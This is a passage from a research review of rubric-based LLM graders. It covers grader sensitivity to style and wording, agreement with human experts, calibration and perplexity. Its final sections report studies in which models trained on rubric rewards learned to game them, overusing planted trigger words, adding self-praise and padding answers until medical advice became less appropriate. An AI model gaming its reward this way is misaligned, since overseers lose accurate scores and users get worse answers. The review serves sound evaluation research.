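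Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "not met") was 0.80 to 0.88, where chance is 0.50. They suspect the criterion's wording influences the grader. The simpler explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, the classifier could learn that an answer is less likely to give an exact drug dose than to recommend seeing a doctor.

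### Trading one sensitivity for another

A narrow question such as "Does it say that salt fails in severe cold?" gives style and padding little chance to affect the verdict.

But the verdict now depends more on that question's exact wording. An answer that says "Salt is no use in an Antarctic winter" meets the criterion above, but fails if the criterion is "gives the temperature at which salt stops working". A grader giving one overall score would probably score it about the same in either case. In a rubric with ten criteria, each could have been written to be stricter or looser, and the criteria also have to be put in some order. If the grader sees all ten at once, each verdict can affect the ones after it.

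Sensitivity to style and sensitivity to rubric wording affect results differently. A model that always writes long, well-formatted answers gains from a style bias on every question, so adding questions won't remove its advantage. Strict wording may instead lower every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged, in which case it matters mainly for pass marks or when comparing scores from two versions of a rubric. Wording changes the ranking when it suits some models' answers better than others', as a criterion that rewards extra detail might.

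The developer also controls the rubric, but not the writing styles of the models being tested. They can shuffle the criteria, average scores over a few orders or grade each criterion separately. If they take these precautions, accepting more sensitivity to the rubric's form in return for less sensitivity to style may be worthwhile. None of these studies rewrote both the answers and the rubrics, so how worthwhile is unknown. A developer could test this fairly simply by grading each answer in its original and padded forms, with several orders and wordings of the same rubric, and comparing how much each change moves the scores.

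## Agreement with human raters: five grading methods compared

Stable scores can still be wrong, so they are usually checked against scores from people who know the subject. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five ways of using a rubric. Giving a model the whole rubric in one prompt usually came closest to the experts' scores, while breaking the rubric into parts made the scores worse more often than it improved them. The study comes from RAND, as does the Judge Reliability Harness, but it varies the grading method instead of the answers.

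### Five ways to use the same rubric

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call contains the instructions, the question, the answer and a description of every score |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, explicit rules, examples and a required justification |
| List of items | Each call checks one required element, yes or no, and a program adds up the results |
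| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria, and the final score combines the grader's subscores |
| DSPy prompt optimisation | DSPy, a software library, searches for the prompt wording and examples that give the smallest error on practice answers |

Decomposition and DSPy both need practice answers with known scores. To save expert time, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write answers that deserved a given score, and kept only those that a second model, o4-mini, scored the same way. An expert then checked the set for wrong scores. For decomposition, an algorithm used 85 of these answers to find the weights that gave the smallest error.

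The four benchmarks differ greatly in size and material.

| Benchmark | What the graders score | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by school students | 1 to 6, from two or three experts |
| HarmBench | 596 answers to harmful requests | 0 to 3, the sum of three people's 0-or-1 verdicts |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with 1 to 22 required items | Average of three biologists |
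| TwistDNA | 70 records of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence | 0 to 6, from one biologist |

The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), all released in 2024 or 2025. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost and because their scores are harder to reproduce.

Error is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a share of the scale's range. An error of 0.12 on PERSUADE's six-point scale is 0.6 points. The table below averages the error over the five graders.

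| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | – | – |
| DSPy | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on every benchmark except BioTAQ, where the list of items did better. Dev and colleagues emphasize a statistically significant drop in error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric. That drop is relative to weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, a model trained specially for grading) that also used the single rubric, so it measures the benefit of a better model. The researchers did not test the five methods against one another for significance, so the methods can be compared only by the averages above and the margins of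 error for each grader.

Some of the worst results also look like failures of particular prompts. On TwistDNA, four of the five graders had exactly the same error with DSPy, and the standard errors in their significance tests match to four decimal places. Four different models would be very unlikely to match this closely if they judged the 70 records independently. They may all have given every record the same score, or a program may have failed to read their replies. Metaprompting on HarmBench shows a similar pattern, with errors of 0.436 or 0.437 for four graders. On the essays, where no such pattern appears, metaprompting did about as well as the single rubric.

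### Where splitting the rubric helped and where it hurt

Two of the methods, decomposition and the list of items, split the rubric. Dev and colleagues used decomposition for the essays and harmful requests, where criteria need interpretation, and the list for the biology tasks, where experts had specified what an answer must contain. Each cell gives the error with the single rubric, then the error with the split rubric.

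| Grader | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

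Decomposition made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's essay scores, but it clearly hurt GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and every grader on HarmBench. The list of items helped the three smaller models on BioTAQ and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. That fits the BioTAQ results, where lists have up to 22 items, but the same three models did worse with separate items on TwistDNA. BioTAQ has only 48 answers, so even the large gain for Claude 3.5 Haiku is just within the margins of error.

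The HarmBench result may reflect the scale more than the quality of the judgments. If the three human raters usually agreed, most of the human scores are 0 or 3. The decomposed rubric produced a weighted average of nine subscores, which will tend to fall between those extremes. Suppose a grader gives every harmful answer 2.4 and every harmless one 0.6. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its error is 0.6 points out of 3, or 0.2, about twice that of GPT-4.1 with the single rubric. This would also explain why decomposition did less damage on the essays, where a middling score is more often correct.

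### Quoted evidence and calibration

A grader that ranks answers well but uses the scale differently from people needs calibration, a rule that converts its scores into the ones human raters would give. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine calibration with a checklist that requires evidence. Their method, RULERS, has three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into 20 checklist items grouped by trait, such as organisation or use of evidence. The list then stays fixed for every answer.
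2. The grader gives each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and supports its judgments with exact quotations. A program checks that the quotations really occur in the text.
3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples predicts the human score from the trait scores. A second step adjusts the predictions so that each score is about as common as it is among the human scores.

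A trait score is the share of available points an essay earns, converted to the grading scale. If an essay gets 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on five items, it has 6 of 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on student essays (ASAP 2.0), summaries (SummHF), essays by learners of English (DREsS) and short texts written from structured data (WebNLG). The figures are weighted kappas with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For the other four methods, the second figure is the kappa after calibration on the same 200 examples.

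| Method | Student essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Texts from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the whole rubric | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.33 → 0.37 | 0.24 → 0.34 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| A separate score for each trait | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Extract relevant parts, then score | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Checklist | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.33 | 0.56 → 0.58 |
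| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On the learners' essays, calibration tripled the checklist's agreement with people without changing any of its judgments, so most of its poor result came from how the scale was used. After calibration, the ordinary checklist and the single overall score were nearly equal on all four datasets. This is consistent with RAND's finding that splitting a rubric rarely improves agreement by itself.

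RULERS kept a large lead on both kinds of essay, but its lead over the calibrated checklist on summaries was only 0.01. With the two Llama models as graders, the checklist did better than RULERS on summaries even without calibration. (Two of the rival methods have identical summary results for the small and large Llama models, which may be an error.)

The quotations probably don't explain RULERS's lead on essays, since removing them lowered the kappa on student essays only from 0.71 to 0.68, still far above every rival. A more likely explanation is that the regression for RULERS could be fitted to the human scores with a separate weight for each trait, while for the rival methods it received only a final score. Feeding the ordinary checklist's individual answers into the same regression would test this. None of the reported ablations removes the regression, so its contribution is unknown.

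Hong and colleagues also tested whether agreement holds when the rubric changes, by giving GPT-4o-mini the original rubric, a reordered version and a paraphrase. Agreement stayed fairly steady for RULERS and generally changed more for methods that put the raw rubric into the prompt. The difference was smaller for the texts written from data, which have a short, simple rubric.

Calibration may explain some of this stability. If a paraphrase makes the grader score every essay half a point lower, a conversion rule fitted to scores under that paraphrase will add the half-point back. Agreement with human raters can also stay steady while individual essays' scores change, because the grader can misgrade different essays under each paraphrase.

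RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per student essay with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 1,400 for a single overall score. It also needs human scores for every new task, although 50 examples gave nearly the same agreement on student essays as 200.

### How fewer levels raise agreement

Agreement also depends on how many verdicts a grader can choose from. For their benchmark of research reports, Sharma and colleagues had graders mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They used macro F1 to measure agreement with nine expert annotators. Macro F1 treats one rater's verdicts as correct, calculates an F1 score for each type of verdict and averages the scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

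Macro F1 for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Both sets of figures come from the same judgments. Sharma and colleagues obtained the two-level figures by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", not by asking the graders a yes-or-no question.

An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how relabelling can have such a large effect.

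| | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partial | Grader: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: satisfied** | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| **Human: partial** | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| **Human: not satisfied** | 4 | 8 | 18 |

The F1 scores for the three verdicts are 0.76, 0.24 and 0.61, with an average of 0.54. Merging the last two levels turns the 15 cases in which one rater chose "partial" and the other "not satisfied" into agreements. Both F1 scores, and so their average, are then 0.76. The average rises because the new measure ignores one kind of mistake, not because the grader is more accurate. The new measure is also easier to do well on by chance.

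Merging the levels also discards information, because a report that half-explains a risk gets the same verdict as one that never mentions it. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart, and the three systems they tested rank in the same order under both schemes. But three systems are too few to establish that partial credit doesn't help, and the gap between the top two was small under both schemes.

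Asking the grader an actual yes-or-no question might give different results again, because a grader without a middle option may pass many of the half-met criteria. Two levels are still a sensible choice for someone who only needs to know whether a report fully meets a requirement.

### Consensus among graders without agreement with people

Disagreement between graders can reveal an unclear rubric, so one low-effort way to improve a rubric may be to find the criteria on which graders disagree and have a model rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026 with five graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They had a model split each rubric into subcriteria, found the ones that divided the graders most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. As a control, they had it edit the same number of other subcriteria in the same way.

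On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert scores, editing the disputed subcriteria raised agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Editing the control subcriteria left it at 0.572, so the choice of subcriteria mattered. But agreement with the experts didn't improve. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.501 before the edits and 0.494 after (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.037 to +0.021). On HealthBench and on USR, a set of dialogue ratings, neither kind of agreement showed a clear change.

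Clarifying a criterion can make graders agree on the wrong reading. For example, a criterion for the salt question might be "mentions the limit of salt's effect", and an answer might say only that salt is no use in Antarctica. Some graders pass it and others fail it. The editor then revises the criterion to require a temperature, and every grader fails the answer. If the human raters had accepted any mention of severe cold, the graders now agree with each other but less with the humans. The editor couldn't have known this, because the procedure uses no human scores. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean.

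The control edits gave slightly better agreement with human raters than the targeted edits on all three datasets, though the differences could be due to chance. Presenting the SummEval rubric as a list of subcriteria, without clarifying any of them, lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480, another case where splitting a rubric failed to bring graders closer to human scores. The editor and three of the five graders were Claude models, so the gain in consensus might be smaller with a more varied group.

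Graders can also share a preference that people don't have. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared correlations among five graders and three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages.

| Criterion | Between two graders | Between a grader and a human | Between two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
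| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two criteria, graders agreed with one another about as well as human raters did, but they agreed much less with the human raters. The gap was smaller for task quality, which the researchers treat as objective because raters can check whether an answer meets the task's constraints.

A simple model shows why averaging more graders won't close such a gap. Suppose each grader's score is the sum of real quality, a preference that all the graders share and random noise, and each human score is the sum of quality and noise. If all these parts are independent and have equal variance, two graders correlate at 2/3 = 0.67, two humans at 1/2 = 0.50, and a grader and a human at 1/√6 = 0.41. Averaging very many graders removes their noise but raises the correlation with one human only to 0.50. Without the shared preference, the correlation would reach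 0.71. The shared preference could be for long answers, and the correlation between graders would not reveal it.

### What perplexity predicts

Some of the agreement between graders and people may come from a shared liking for conventional writing. In 2025, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared scores from prompted graders with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual definition is

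perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i )

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_i is the probability the model gave token i after reading the task and all the earlier tokens. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Familiar phrasing lowers perplexity, while odd word choices and broken grammar raise it. The calculation involves no rubric or judgment from the model.

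The researchers used eight datasets with human scores and prompted the graders in three ways: with a general request to rate quality, with the name of a criterion, and with a full rubric that defined the criterion and its score levels. For criteria about how a text reads, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. Results for individual criteria varied widely. (The correlations are positive, presumably because the researchers reversed the sign so that predictable text counts as good.)

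| Criterion | Perplexity | Criterion name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Completeness | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.444 | 0.339 |

Perplexity beat the full rubric on only three of the eight datasets and for only two of the five models tested with both. It was a poor guide to whether a dialogue reply used the facts supplied to it, with correlations of at most 0.11. GPT-4 Turbo, whose perplexity the researchers didn't measure, was the best prompted grader. The full rubric hardly helped it, raising its average correlation from 0.468 with only the name of the criterion to 0.469.

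The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current graders may make better use of rubrics. Even so, the result suggests that a grader could ignore the rubric, prefer text resembling what it would write itself, and still agree quite well with people on readability and fluency. High agreement on those criteria is therefore weak evidence that the grader applied the rubric, though the result doesn't show that prompted graders rely on predictability.

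Perplexity can even reward padding. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 8, and someone repeats ten of those tokens at the end. A model might predict the repeated tokens almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.1, because they already appear in the answer. The perplexity of the whole answer then falls to about 4.1, so the padded answer scores much better although it contains nothing new.

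On FLASK's logical correctness criterion, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B, which mostly gave high scores to both right and wrong answers. Murugadoss and colleagues think a grader has to be able to solve a problem to score its solution, an ability that a detailed description of each score level doesn't provide.

### The limits of human scores as a standard

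Disagreement between human raters limits how well any grader can match them. If two raters' scores correlate at r, even a grader that perfectly measured what their scores have in common would correlate with one rater at only √r. For linguistic acceptability in the Indian-language data, r is 0.357, so the ceiling is about 0.60. The graders' correlation of 0.207 is far below that, so rater noise can't be the only reason it is low.

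A grader can reach higher agreement with the average of several raters than with a single rater, because averaging removes some of the noise. Mukherjee and colleagues show that this can reverse a conclusion. On task quality, graders had a correlation of 0.418 with individual humans, below the 0.474 between two humans. Their correlation with the average of three humans was 0.519. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would make the graders look better than people, but only because the average is less noisy than one person's ratings.

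In FLASK, the human raters' alpha for readability is 0.089, which implies a ceiling of about 0.48 on correlation with human scores, even when those scores are the average of three raters. Perplexity's correlation of 0.731 is well above that ceiling, so it may rest on too few answers. FLASK also reports a correlation of 1.000 between perplexity and human scores for harmlessness, which is hard to believe unless the number of answers was tiny.

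The choice of raters also matters. In RAND's study, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric was about 3 percentage points closer to the expert essay scores than three administrative assistants were, and about 1.5 points closer to the biologists' scores than three research assistants were, though only the essay difference was significant. Scores from quickly trained non-experts would therefore have been a worse standard than the model's own scores. Dev and colleagues also suspect that wrong expert labels and ambiguous questions caused some of the remaining error.

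Averaging scores doesn't remove preferences that the raters share. People can let a general impression affect their scores on every criterion, as the essay audit found, and the experts in Wu and Aji's experiment favoured longer answers even when they rated only accuracy. None of the comparisons in this section tests whether its human raters had either bias. Calibration could make the problem worse, because a regression fitted to such scores would also reward whatever the raters rewarded.

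Suppose each human score is the sum of quality, a preference for length and random noise, all independent and with equal variance. A grader that measures quality but also rewards length as much as the raters do has a correlation of 0.82 with a human rater, compared with only 0.58 for a grader that measures quality alone. A developer who chose between them by agreement would pick the one that rewards padding. The developer could measure how much the raters themselves reward length by having them also score padded copies of some answers, without telling them which are copies.

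## Training on rubric scores: what happens to answer length

A test with a fixed set of rewrites covers only the changes the experimenter thought of. Training is a harder test of the grader, because the model generates thousands of answers and shifts towards whatever scores well. A bias that affects few scores in a fixed test can therefore affect nearly every answer the trained model writes.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader to study how a model learns to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of its own answer. In six of eight runs, the model learned to overuse the feature. On instruction-following tasks, this took 116 training steps for the favoured words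 and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful answers and self-praise was more common in failures, so learning the task itself pushed the model towards the words.

Length wasn't one of the planted features. But longer answers often meet more criteria, so by the same reasoning a length bias should be easy to find.

### From criteria to a weighted reward

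Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, introduced the method that most of this research uses. It works as follows:

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A grader, here GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
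4. A program combines the verdicts into a reward: the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. The weights are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A pitfall criterion describes avoiding a fault, so an answer without the fault earns the points.
5. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the average for the group. It makes the text of above-average answers more probable and the text of below-average ones less probable.

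Suppose the rubric for the salt question has one criterion of each kind: salt lowers the freezing point (Essential), the effect stops at about −21 °C (Important), another de-icer exists (Optional), and the answer avoids claiming that salt works at any temperature (Pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. With four answers instead of 16, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Weight earned | Reward | Difference from average |
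|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing point only | 1.9 | 0.66 | −0.21 |
| Freezing point and limit | 2.6 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| The same, plus a sentence on calcium chloride | 2.9 | 1.00 | +0.14 |
| Freezing point and limit, plus three sentences on winter driving | 2.6 | 0.90 | +0.03 |

The sentences on winter driving don't lower the answer's score. The answer scores above average, so GRPO makes them more probable along with everything else in it. Over many questions, this effect should average out for padding that is unrelated to the reward, but it won't for padding that tends to accompany better coverage.

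In a second version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Training on these ratings did best overall, scoring 35.9% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions, compared with 31.7% for ratings against a reference answer and 23.9% for plain ratings without a rubric. A fixed generic rubric with a conciseness criterion did worse than question-specific rubrics, but the two differed in too many other ways to isolate the criterion's effect.

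### Five graders with the same rubrics

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed the grader in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (a different paper from Soumik's *Judging the Judges*). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions for 100 steps with each of five graders. Each grader saw a list of criteria without weights or labels and gave one overall rating.

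The table shows HealthBench scores under two limits on answer length. Scores at the 8,192-token limit cover all 3,931 English questions, while the other columns cover a sample of 1,000 and leave out Qwen3-235B.

| Grader used in training | Score, 8,192-token limit | Score, 1,024-token limit | Average characters, 1,024-token limit | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
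| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

All four measured models wrote much longer answers after training, and the limit hides some of the growth because many answers ran into it. (The paper's text gives 2,930 characters for the GPT-4o-mini run, which doesn't match its table.)

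The model trained with gpt-oss-120b depended most on length. It comfortably beat the untrained model under the long limit but scored lower than it under the short one. Either much of its useful advice came late in the answer, or the HealthBench grader marked it down because its answers were cut off. Answers grew least in the Gemini run, which had the second-best score under the short limit, so a good score under that limit didn't require the longest answers.

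GPT-4o-mini was also the HealthBench grader, which may have raised the score of the model it had trained. When Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from another family, that score fell from 0.339 to 0.308, while the score of the model DeepSeek had trained fell only from 0.338 to 0.332.

### Combining two graders

Liu and colleagues also tried combining two graders, a method they call RaRE. It first looks at how sure each grader is. Instead of taking only the rating a grader gives, a program reads the probabilities the grader assigned to each rating from 1 to 5. From these it calculates the expected rating and the variance, and it weights the grader by

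confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one grader is certain of a 4, and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, their variances are 0 and 1, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, which is closer to the first grader's rating.

The method then ignores answers on which the graders disagree strongly. On medical questions, if the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the answer gets the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so GRPO makes it neither more nor less probable.

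With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as graders, RaRE scored 0.364, above the 0.339 of the best single grader. Weighting by confidence without ignoring disagreements scored 0.330. But the results changed erratically with the threshold. For a simpler combination of Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273. These jumps look more like chance variation in training than an effect of the threshold. The confidence intervals don't account for that variation, so it may also explain some of the difference between the five single graders.

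There is little evidence that combining graders limited answer length. Nothing in the method refers to length, and the filter can't remove a preference for longer answers that both graders share. The combination that included Gemini produced the shortest answers, but answers also stayed short when Gemini was the only grader. The paper gives no average length for the best combination.

### Why the answers get longer

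Longer answers may score higher because they meet more criteria, because the grader credits vague mentions, or because the rubric has no penalty for irrelevant material. The five-grader experiment only partly separates these explanations. Since the rubrics were the same, the differences in length between runs must come from the graders or from chance, but a missing penalty could still have let answers grow longer in every run. Because each grader gave a single rating, the scores can't show whether the extra text met criteria or the grader rated longer answers higher regardless.

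Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, could separate the causes better because their graders gave a verdict on each criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the grader, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the verdicts.

The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, often gave credit for vague mentions. In medicine, among the criteria it had newly begun to mark as met, the share by weight that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The wrongly credited answers met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or matched the criterion's topic but not its claim.

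With the better grader, answers still grew in the medical run, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, so the longer answers did meet more criteria, but they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't use it. Their average ratings, on a 1–7 scale, rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness but fell from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness and from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness.

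The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, and under 9% was on criteria for avoiding something. Across answers to the same question from different stages of training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with scores on the inclusion criteria and almost none with scores on the others. This is only a correlation, and the instructions for judging without the rubric favoured a short, accurate answer over a long one with errors. Still, if an accurate grader gives the same pattern, leniency can't be the whole explanation.

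*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence by editing an untrained model's medical answers and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for added 22.7. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. In science, where the criteria asked for things like derivations, naming an item added nothing, but extra material still added 10.8. Lengthening an answer can therefore raise its reward, whether the additions are bare mentions or real elaboration.

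### What happens with a penalty for length or irrelevance

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Liu and colleagues' simple length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But these scores come from the test with the 1,024-token limit, which cut many of the unpenalised answers short. With the longer limit, the unpenalised model scored 0.339, so the penalty may lower the score when answers aren't cut short.

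Training only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA) produced similarly short answers, averaging 1,629 characters. The score was practically unchanged at 0.295. But the reward also rose more slowly during training, so the answers may have stayed short partly because the model had learned less.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares more remedies, with three training runs for each. The base model is Qwen3-4B. The medical rubrics have 27 to 32 criteria on average. In the table, coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score under a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

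| Training | Average characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same, with changed weights | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| The same, with a criterion for staying in scope | 10,600 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Grouped criteria | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
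| Grouped criteria, with a criterion for staying in scope | 9,200 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| Weighted sum, kept close to the original model | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Ordinary training raised coverage and halved appropriateness. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the referral in a long text. The measured drop in appropriateness depends on the grader. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was used for the table, and 8 points with a model from the same family as the training grader.

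Under the criterion for staying in scope, an answer must address the question and suit the person asking. The criterion improved appropriateness by 8 points without lowering coverage, although answers got only slightly shorter. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the criterion has nearly the same requirements as the physicians' criteria. It also seems to penalise detail too readily. In a sample of answers that failed the criterion when only detail had been added, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged about two-thirds of the failures unwarranted.

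Changing the weights didn't help. The reweighted version tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored duplicates and formatting, and gave needless medical tests a weight of −1. But only 2.6% of the criteria covered such tests, so this was a weak trial of negative criteria.

Grouping worked better. A model divided each rubric into two to five parts, such as recognising an emergency, and rewrote each part as a single description. An answer earns a part's points only if it meets every requirement and avoids a stated failure, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. Easy points therefore can't make up for a missed decision within the same part. Removing the stated failures lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

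The paper slightly overstates its evidence when it concludes that length did not cause the decline. It bases this on a run in which halving the limit made answers 42% shorter and barely improved appropriateness. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and appropriateness was much higher in the run that averaged 4,100 characters. That run also learned less, so the comparison doesn't isolate length either. A test in which both models had a limit of 2,048 tokens provides better evidence. A grader without a rubric preferred the model trained on grouped criteria in 83% of the medical comparisons it could decide, so grouping seems to do more than shorten answers.

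A penalty that applies only to very long answers may miss most of the growth in length. Every rubric-trained run in the table penalized answers above 4,096 tokens, the same threshold that *EvoRubric* (2026) uses. At roughly four characters per token, an answer of 11,700 characters has about 2,900 tokens, so the penalty would not apply to it.

Answers don't always get longer during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), they shrank to almost nothing when the ordinary training method rewarded only the outcome. With the rubric reward but no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable, and with both, their length stayed steady. In the mathematics training in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), answers became much shorter even though the grader used a rubric, which was the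 opposite of the problem in medicine. The remedy was a penalty that, judging by its formula, applies to outputs below 200 units of length, and it raised the best validation accuracy by 4.7%.
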